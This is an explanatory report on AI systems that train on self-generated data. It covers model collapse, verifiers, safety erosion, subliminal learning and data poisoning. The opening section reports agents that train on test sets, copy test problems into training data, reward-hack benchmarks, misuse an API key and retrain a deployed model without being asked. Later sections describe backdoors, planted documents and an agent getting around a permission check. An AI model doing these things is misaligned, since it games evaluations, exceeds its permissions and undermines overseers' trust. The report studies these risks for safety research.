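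Even the final rules left room for mistakes and disagreement. The public copy of BFCL has a part labelled "train" that contains the test. In the ten-hour BFCL runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on this part, apparently without noticing that it was the test. (Its 89% came from the same benchmark, presumably in a run that passed the judge.) It is also debatable whether an agent breaks the rules if it studies the test questions its model got wrong and writes new examples to cover the same weaknesses. The judge's instructions allowed looking at the questions, and in RSIBench-Data, finding weaknesses and building data to fix them was the whole task.

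Unclear instructions don't explain the cases in which an agent copied test problems into its training data and labelled them as such in its own code, because the rule against this was clear. They are also a poor explanation for the BaitBench results, where a rule that named the shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. Asking agents to record a judgement on the validity of each experiment made almost no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without). It is fair to call these cases "disobedience" if the word means only that the agent acted against a clear instruction, whatever the reason. An agent that has learned from its training to pursue scores would behave this way without wanting to defy anyone. Whether control over its own data would give a system further reasons to act against instructions is a separate question.

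The misuse of the OpenAI key is harder to classify. The agent stated the rule correctly and broke it more than four hours later. If the rule had dropped out of its context, as Rank and colleagues suspect, a shorter session or a repeated reminder would have prevented the breach. In another run, Claude was considering a ready-made model when it reread the instruction and went back to the base model. That is at least consistent with agents following a rule better when it is in their context.

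Overreach is the best explanation for the kelp experiment. The agent broke no instruction, fine-tuning is a standard way to improve a model, and the agent's choice depended on which tools it had and whether there was an easier fix. BaitBench provides weaker evidence for the same explanation. Reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest solution easier to find. The rate did not follow this pattern on the task with repeated customers, where looking up past spending remained the easiest approach at every data size.

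Unclear instructions could also explain the kelp experiment, because the request did not say whether the agent could change the model. Repeating the task with an explicit ban on changing the model would help test this. If the agent repaired the application instead, the wording would have been the main problem. If it retrained the model anyway, a company could not rely on wording and would need technical barriers, such as separate permissions for training a model and deploying it.

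BaitBench gives some reason to doubt that an explicit ban would be enough to stop an agent from replacing a model that other people depend on. But BaitBench's rule was about how to solve a prediction task. Replacing such a model is a much bigger step, and an agent might treat a ban on it differently. The rate of flagged runs also varies too much between tasks to safely predict the rate on a new one. With an explicit rule in place, the judges flagged Opus 4.6 in 14% of its runs on PostTrainBench and 73% on BaitBench.

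PostTrainBench and BaitBench both instructed the agent to work alone and not to ask anyone for guidance, which probably affected their results. An agent that was unsure whether it could use a dataset had to guess or do without it. At the retailer, an agent could send an engineer a one-line question before it changed the model. Neither benchmark shows how often agents would ask if they could.

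## Does a model get better or worse by learning from its own data?

Even an agent that follows every rule may damage a model by training it on the model's own output. Repeated self-training has improved some models and badly damaged others. The outcome depends mainly on whether the original data stays in the training set and whether anything outside the model checks the new data.

### The simplest case

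A normal distribution (the bell curve) is about the simplest model that can generate data. It has two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher takes 100 measurements from a real population and repeats this cycle:

1. Calculate the mean and variance of the 100 values. This is the training step.
2. Draw 100 new values at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
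3. Discard the old values and start again with the new ones.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The estimated variance is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean x̄ lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 0.99 times with 100 values. Each later round starts from the previous estimate and shrinks it by the same factor on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up.

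Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant but only slows the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% doesn't make up for a fall of 10%, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 rounds, the variance in a typical run has fallen to about 36% of its starting value.

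Rare cases disappear long before the variance reaches zero. Suppose the retailer's model wrote all 2,000 of its training conversations, and one was about a recalled toy. If the next model learned the proportions perfectly, each conversation it wrote would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being about the toy. The next batch of 2,000 would leave the toy out with probability (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. A model trained on that batch would give the toy a probability of zero, and no later batch could bring it back. A common topic can also become rarer by chance, but it has many rounds in which to recover.

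Suresh and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a word has vanished after a given number of rounds. After ten rounds, the chance is about 84% for a word that occurred once in the original data, 18% for one that occurred ten times, and less than one in ten million for one that occurred 100 times. They also show that the number of rounds before a normal distribution collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With millions of examples per round, random sampling alone would therefore take an extremely long time to ruin a model, if training fits the data almost perfectly.

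### Replacing data and adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process "model collapse" and divide it into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. Random sampling is one cause. Errors also arise when a model is too simple for the data or the training procedure fits it imperfectly, and the next generation learns these errors as if they were facts.

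Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on real articles, which lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 115 to 34. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64. They trained the next generation on these outputs, which formed a data set the same size as the original. Later generations predicted the real articles less well, though still far better than the model had before any fine-tuning. When the researchers also included a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

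The generated text increasingly consisted of passages that the first model assigned a high probability. Part of this narrowing probably came from beam search, the procedure the models used to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual text even when the model has learned about it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such studies largely assumed that new data replaces old data. They found that if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, the error stays bounded. The normal distribution gives an idea of why. To keep the calculation simple, hold the variance σ² fixed and look only at the mean. With replacement, each round shifts the estimated mean by a random amount with variance σ²/n, so after k rounds the expected squared error is kσ²/n. If all the old batches stay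 in the training set, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data and shifts the mean by only 1/k as much. The expected squared error is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < 1.65 σ²/n

With 100 values per batch, the mean after 100 rounds is typically off by one standard deviation if each new batch replaces the old data, and by about 0.13 standard deviations if it is added to the old data. By then the real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, but it still helps because each new batch has less influence than the one before.

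The two results rest on different assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each generation learns only from a fixed-size, unselected batch of the previous generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that all earlier data is kept, so the training set and the cost of training grow every round. They generated their synthetic data by random sampling and leave open what happens when a model generates text deterministically. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that replacing the data each round leads to collapse in three settings, including the fine-tuning of language models, and *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports that accumulating data avoids collapse in the same three settings.

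Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena that researchers call collapse, and the one they rule out is an error that grows without limit. A model could still get somewhat worse and then level off without collapsing in this sense. Their result is therefore consistent with the minor decline that Shumailov and colleagues found when they kept 10% of the real data.

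It is natural to assume that data accumulates when a model is pretrained on the web, since old pages mostly stay online. The assumption is less natural for a scheduled loop like the retailer's, where each Sunday's training set replaces the previous one unless someone keeps the old one. A developer who wants to protect the real data also has to know which data is real. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynthSentry* that developers often have text of mixed and undocumented origin. This is a smaller problem for a company that has kept an old copy of its data or a reliable data manifest.

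### What a verifier adds

None of these calculations includes a check on the generated data, and adding one changes the results considerably. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one of eight attempts. If a program runs every attempt and keeps only those that give the right output, all the training examples for that problem are correct. The model wrote them, but only the test results showed which eighth of its attempts to imitate. That information amounts to log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for each answer kept.

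A filter that kept one answer in eight at random would discard just as many answers without improving the data, because one in eight of the remaining answers would still be right. Any filter that accepts every answer with the same probability leaves the mix of answers unchanged.

In Absolute Zero, Python's checks supplied the missing information. But a verifier adds information only about what it measures, and it can't select an answer the model never produces.

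### Code models that review their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested what happens when the checks are weaker. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a review method selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selection. They compared three kinds of review:

- No review, with every program going into the training set.
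- A fixed check, which accepted programs that Python could compile or that met simple limits on length and repetition.
- Self-review, in which the model wrote 20,000 programs and the software kept 25% of them. It ranked them by how probable the model found the code, or by how strongly the model preferred the label "good" to "bad".

All four models ended well below their starting scores on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. For each model, the table shows the fixed check and the form of self-review that ended with the highest score.

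| Model (weights) | Start | No review | Best fixed check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Scores probably fell this fast because much of the code was wrong and the models learned to imitate it. Random sampling can't explain the speed. Under a normal distribution, a loop with 5,000 samples per round should take thousands of rounds to collapse, but SantaCoder without review lost almost half its score in the first round.

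The fixed checks did little to prevent this because they don't test whether a program does its job. After ten rounds with the compilation check, 89.4% of a sample of 500 programs passed a test of whether the code would run. But that test also passed programs that stopped because a software library was missing, and these made up 78% of the sample. Only 11.4% ran without error, and even those could have given the wrong result.

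Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs verification from outside the model. Their theory partly supports this. They prove that self-review has no effect if a model gives everything it writes the same acceptance score, since the mix of programs stays the same. They also report that approval scores rose while correctness fell, which they call a "rubber stamp". Self-review still produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, which suggests that its rankings were still somewhat useful. It did much worse on a second benchmark, MBPP+, where StarCoder2 and Code Llama ended higher with no review than with the methods in the table.

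The differences between review methods may be largely due to chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's scores of 7.3% and 7.9% are one problem apart. In another test, the team reversed some of the compilation check's decisions. Qwen2.5-Coder kept 4% of its original score on the standard version of HumanEval with 5% of decisions reversed, but 26% with 20% reversed, which is more than the 23% it kept with none reversed. A check that makes more mistakes should not work better, so the difference is probably variation between runs. The overall decline is much larger and appears in every model.

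### Telling the failures apart

Lost diversity, reinforced errors and gaming of the judge can each lower a model's quality, but they require different remedies.

A model loses diversity when it stops producing some of what it once could. This happened in the OPT-125m experiment, where keeping 10% of the real data prevented most of the damage. An average score may hardly move at first, because few test questions concern rare cases. For the retailer, counting the kinds of complaint in each week's training set would be a more sensitive measure.

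When a model trains on its own errors, its output can stay varied, but more of it is wrong. In Song and colleagues' unreviewed loop, the share of programs that failed for reasons other than a timeout, a missing library or an undefined name rose from 42.8% after one round to 64.2% after five. Each round's bugs went into the next round's training set. Adding a little fresh data may not be enough to counter this. When fresh, verified code made up about 5% of each training set, the model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% without it.

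Gaming happens when training favours output that exploits a flaw in the judge that scores it. One example is Composer's broken commands, which Cursor's pipeline never counted as failures. More training on the same score strengthens such behaviour. The typical sign is that the judge's score rises while an independent measure stays flat or falls. The remedy is to fix the judge, as Cursor did.

A loop can have more than one of these problems at once. For example, a judge that favours one style of reply will reward that style and also reduce the variety of replies.

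### The dispute over synthetic data

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, objects to synthetic data on broader grounds. He called the industry's turn to it "a big mistake" in an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls the idea behind his objection the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update its approximations from experience.

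Sutton's objection would apply even if no model ever collapsed. Generated data can't include what its generator leaves out. If the retailer's model wrongly predicts how customers react to a late parcel, it can generate a million conversations about late parcels without exposing the mistake, whereas a few real customers might reveal it. Sutton gives other people's minds as an example of something that nobody can synthesise. He also objects that someone has to decide which data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that he thinks AI should learn to do without. This second objection is weaker for a system like Absolute Zero, which writes its own tasks, although people chose the types of task. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, so he has a commercial interest in that approach.

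Laboratories justify training on synthetic data by pointing to a shortage of human text. The Next Web cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. These figures show how far the practice has spread but don't measure how well it works. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text in a fine-tuning test, which is a little evidence that it need not do harm. But the test was small, and the text had not passed through repeated generations.

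Supporters also cite successes in domains with clear rules. Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* uses the progress from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two game-playing programs, as an argument for learning from self-generated data. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game a program plays against itself has a reliable result. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks.

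Sutton and the laboratories disagree less than the word "mistake" implies. Sutton's examples are people and the physical world, where a simulation may be wrong in ways that nobody notices. The laboratories' best evidence comes from games, proofs and code, where a rule or a program can check whether an answer is right. The dispute is about tasks in between, such as customer service, where a model can write plausible examples but only customers can show how they react.

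### When a loop improves, stalls or declines

Self-training loops have improved models when an outside check measured the target skill and the model already succeeded some of the time. SEAL used questions with known answers to choose which self-edits to learn from, and Absolute Zero used Python to check solutions. Both started from models trained on large amounts of human text, and SEAL's gain came from only two rounds. Neither result shows that improvement can continue indefinitely.

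A loop stalls once its judge can no longer distinguish the remaining errors from right answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 25% contain careless slips, and 15% come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the slips, and 90% of the misunderstandings. If each new version reproduces the approved mix exactly, the loop goes as follows:

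| Round | Right | Slips | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 77.1% | 3.6% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% |

Most of the gain comes in the first round, and accuracy never passes 80%. The misunderstandings keep becoming more common even as the overall score rises. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, summarising earlier research, reports a similar pattern when models revise their own written answers: the gains usually run out after a few rounds. Those revisions don't change the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

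Models trained repeatedly on their own output have gotten worse when each round's output replaced the earlier data and nothing tested whether that output was correct. Both conditions were present in Song and colleagues' training loops, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Repeating the same five rounds, once with tests of each program's output and once with all the earlier data kept, would separate the two effects.

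## How can harmful behaviour enter through data that looks harmless?

A model in a self-training loop can stay accurate and still change in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. It may become more willing to help with a crime, pick up a preference that nobody gave it, or learn to respond to a secret phrase. Researchers have produced all these changes using data in which a reader would find little or nothing wrong.

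### Experience from harmless tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in a way nobody intended. They tested models before and after the models trained themselves. Some models used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model trains on programming puzzles it has written. The puzzles contained nothing harmful, but every model that trained on its own data gave fewer safe responses afterwards. In runs of 200 training steps, the decline was gradual.

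One likely reason is that the training rewarded only correct answers to puzzles, so it never rewarded refusing, which is the right response to a request for help with a crime. Another agent in the study, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards. Nobody had asked for a change in this study, unlike in Irregular's experiment, where an agent removed a model's refusals because users had complained about them.

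Extra safety training at the end helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. But the size of the loss is hard to interpret because some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which usually have little safety training to lose. A base model can also seem safe because its answer to a harmful request is too garbled to be useful. Training that improves its answers would then lower its safety score.

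Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that learn from experience without changing their weights. After each task, software condenses what the agent did into a short note. For each new task, the software adds the three most relevant notes to the prompt. In the main experiments, all the notes came from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing chores in a simulated household. The team then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how often the agents carried them out.

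With notes from a fixed set of harmless tasks, the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests, by anywhere from under 2 to 14 percentage points. A longer prompt alone can make a model less careful, so the team also tried replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents. Here the agents had gathered their notes as they worked.

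| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore explains most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes described how to do something, either a general routine such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside, or a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. The notes contained nothing about when to stop. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time.

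Some of these cases don't involve any loss of caution. In the household simulation, 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, came from notes that mainly taught the agent the correct format for its commands. Without the notes, the agent had apparently tried to carry out the harmful task and failed, so its earlier safety score was too high. Making such an agent more competent is as dangerous in practice as making an agent less cautious, but the remedy is different because this agent still has to learn to refuse.

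### Storing refusals

Letting the agent remember its refusals too is a partial fix. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the experience from harmless ones. When the notes recorded only how the agent had carried out the harmful tasks, the agent became even less safe. When they included refusals, harmful actions rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it began to refuse some of them. For example, a retailer's model with many stored refusals might refuse to tell a customer how to dispose of a damaged battery.

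A written warning also had only a partial effect in Shao and colleagues' study. They let a coding agent summarise strategies from its work on ordinary software problems, then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any stored strategies and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as "references" rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

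Customers sometimes give high ratings to bad decisions. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer service conversations, and the agent behaved acceptably until about the 60th. The exact point of change is uncertain because they tested it on only ten questions at a time. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to associate refunds with high ratings and began offering them too freely. If a retailer's model judged its own replies by customers' reactions, it could select this conversation as a good training example, and the tendency to offer refunds too freely would then be trained into its weights.

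Choosing the best of several answers can also remove refusals. Shao and colleagues optimised an agent's working procedure for ordinary programming tasks. The resulting procedure writes three solutions and combines or selects among them. The refusal rate for harmful programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step favoured detailed solutions and a refusal has little detail. A filter that picks training examples for thoroughness could discard refusals for the same reason, even without a rule against them.

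### A loop that rewards safety

Self-generated data doesn't always make a model less safe. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, describe a loop called Self-MOA, which they tested on four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. In each round:

1. Helper models rewrite harmful requests to make their purpose less obvious. The starting stock has 12,400 requests.
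2. The model being trained writes several answers to each one.
3. One separate model scores the answers for safety, and another scores them for helpfulness.
4. The software forms pairs of better and worse answers. After about 1,000 pairs, it trains the model to prefer the better ones, giving safety 99% of the weight.

Rewritten requests that draw out a harmful answer are used in later rounds, so the training concentrates on the model's current weaknesses. After five to eight rounds, the models' average safety score on harmful requests improved by 41.2%. Their score was also 17.1% better than that of models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, although Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. Human raters also preferred Self-MOA, by a smaller margin of 7.9% for safety.

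The first of these gains, 41.2%, looks larger because it measures recovery from an unsafe state. Saha and colleagues had deliberately removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers, and they caution that the results may differ for a model that already has safety training. The comparison with human labels is fairer because both methods started from the same models.

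Self-MOA also depends on outside judges. The models wrote their own answers, but other models decided which were safe, so if those judges misread a request, the trained model would learn the wrong behaviour. The contrast with Absolute Zero suggests that what the loop scores is important. In Absolute Zero, Python checked only whether an answer was correct, and safety declined. Self-MOA scored safety directly, and safety improved, though helpfulness on harmless requests fell by about 4%.

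### A preference hidden in numbers

In the examples so far, a careful reader could at least guess what the data might teach. A note about lighting a stove shows an agent lighting a stove. Subliminal learning is stranger, because a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in July 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of their experiments as follows:

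1. A prompt tells a model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal, for instance pandas.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362. It does this 30,000 times.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and 10,000 of the rest become the training set.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the "student", trains on these numbers without ever seeing the prompt.
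5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a copy that had no special prompt.

Students of a teacher model that favoured pandas named the panda more often than control students did. The effect was stronger for some politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

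The effect is not universal. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect for any preference. van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why, but they think finding out might help developers prevent the problem.

### Why reading the data doesn't help

A content filter that looks for mentions of the trait finds none here, because every example left after filtering is a list of numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

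The lists must still differ from ordinary ones, or the student couldn't learn anything from them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the difference lies in how often each number occurs. They counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small models called Pythia, and 5% to 36% in a second family, OLMo.

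Much of the signal can lie in a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of lists. No single list would look suspicious, but a reviewer might notice the excess by counting the numbers in the whole data set and comparing the counts with those from an unbiased set. Testing the student model for the teacher model's trait might also miss the main change. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also acquire preferences related to the teacher's, and these often grow more than the original one.

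### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about models that begin with the same weights. Tang and colleagues summarise it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on an input x respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

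ηJᵀJd

To see whether this change points in the same direction as d, multiply the two:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative for any x. Training on a list of numbers will therefore move the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, just as training on a conversation about pandas would. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, so the guarantee wouldn't hold.

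The theorem does not establish whether the movement is large enough to noticeably change the student's behaviour. It also applies only loosely to the experiment with prompted teachers, because those teachers have the same weights as the student and differ only in their prompts.

Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters by varying what the teacher and student models had in common. They used small models, mostly with 160 million weights, and fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and how much the probability typically rose in those students.

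| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur when teacher and student don't share a starting point, but it is usually much weaker. Sharing only the initial random weights doesn't produce the full effect, and in the OLMo family it gave no advantage over sharing only the training text. The strong results come from teachers and students that are the same finished model. This is normally the case in a self-training loop, because each version trains on output from a version with almost the same weights.

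### The dispute over training settings

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile and depends on one training technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small add-on like the one in SEAL, so that the model uses W + BA (up to a scaling factor) instead of its original weights W. B and A are narrow matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

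Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) reached a different conclusion about rank. When they adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared, and students with the smallest add-ons picked up the most from the teacher. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

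Full training can pass on a trait too, but it needs far more examples. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect with full training in a small Pythia model. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer from larger LoRA add-ons as well, by penalising large changes to them. They argue that a restricted student can't easily learn the details of thousands of lists, and that a general shift towards liking cats is a simpler way to match them.

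This is awkward for developers, who use small add-ons and such penalties partly to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. However, the 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, and an ordinary developer would choose the rate for other reasons. Nobody seems to have contradicted Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts, so a test under one prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

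### Skills, triggers and cheating

A liking for cats is harmless. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether students also acquire more complicated behaviour.

Researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student model then trained on 90,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French to 23.5% of requests with women's names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of requests with women's names the teacher had not trained on, and none with men's names. It had learned part of a conditional rule, which is harder to detect than a general habit because the model behaves normally until a request happens to meet the condition.

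In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, while the original model tried in 10.9%.

In both of these cases, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text it writes. A company that trains a small model from its own large one can use these probabilities, but someone who collects text from the web can't. Ordinary text was enough to pass on a simpler skill, counting letters. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student's accuracy at this task rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the add-ons covered fewer parts of both models. The students always performed worse than their teachers.

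### Passing on a bias by selection

A model that only selects training data, and writes none, may still be able to pass on a preference. Feng and colleagues tested an existing method called logit-linear selection. It starts with a collection of requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and gives every pair the score

[log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

Here π is the probability the selecting model assigns to a reply, p is the request, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies, and s is a prompt that describes a bias, such as a love of owls. If the two replies are equally likely without s, and the preferred reply is twice as likely as the rejected one with s, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student model on them.

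The student can acquire the bias even though nobody wrote any new examples. Feng and colleagues saw no transfer when the penalty that keeps the student close to its original version was weak, so this route also depends on the training settings. A person deliberately chose the bias and calculated the scores, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with its own preference would select data this way unprompted.

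### Planted documents

Outsiders can also deliberately plant harmful material in training data, which is called data poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of several sizes.

Larger models usually train on more data, but if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, the extra clean data offers little protection. In a collection of a million documents, 250 are 0.025%. In a billion, they are 0.000025%, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would almost certainly see none of them. The trigger in this research was simple, though, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents or might be impossible to implant this way.

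A system that gathers its own data gives an attacker more opportunities. Suppose each weekly round independently has a 2% chance of taking in a poisoned source. Over a year, the chance that at least one round does so is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. A developer who builds a fixed dataset faces the risk once and has time to examine the data.

Attackers who know the system's selection criteria can also write pages that score well on them. The agents in PARETORSI-GYM returned to some of the same datasets regardless of which model they were training, and this kind of repetition could help an attacker guess where to plant material.

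Restricting the source of the data reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Although the retailer's model learns only from the company's own conversations, anyone can start one. If an attacker sent 250 of the 50,000 messages in a week, a random selection of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. If the attacker's messages had the features the model uses to identify good examples, it might select all 250, or 12.5% of the training set. Selection can therefore multiply an attacker's share of the data, although Souly and colleagues' result doesn't establish how many conversations it would take to change a model like this.

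Harmful behaviour can also enter through the tests that guide self-improvement. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave poisoned tests to three coding agents that rewrite their own software and instructions. Under some conditions, later versions of the agents wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and the fault often survived further rounds of improvement with clean tests. Other attempts failed, and one of the three systems was vulnerable only after the researchers had changed one of its internal prompts. The models' weights stayed fixed, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

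### What a successor inherits

A model can inherit a fault from an earlier version if developers build it from that version's weights or train it on data that version wrote or selected. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates inheritance through data with two coding agents that both get around a permission check to finish a job. One keeps no record of the trick, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again. A new model trained on records of this work may learn the trick as normal practice, even if someone has since deleted the saved skill.

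If the retailer restores earlier weights, the faulty version's replies stay in the pool of conversations. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with nearly the same weights, as the restored and faulty versions have, so removing only the visibly bad replies might not be enough.

Whether a fault grows or fades over many generations depends on how the model selects its training data. The number-list experiments tested a single step from teacher to student, and the student usually acquired a weaker version of a complex trait. If each step passed on half the trait's strength, about 3% would remain after five steps. But selection can make a fault grow instead. For example, replies that offer needless refunds might make up 5% of the pool but get high ratings. If the model picks them at twice the average rate, they make up 10% of the next training set. If the new version then produces such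 replies at that rate and the selection stays the same, their share can double again.

If an old model and its successor have the same fault, the successor may have inherited it, or both may have learned it separately from the same flawed reward. In the second case, deleting the old model's data wouldn't remove the fault. Gong and colleagues therefore call for independent tests of the later models and records of where each piece of training material came from. The retailer's data manifest would have to record which version of the model wrote each reply and which version selected it, since the text of the reply may not show either.

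## Does choosing its own inputs give a system a reason to steer them?

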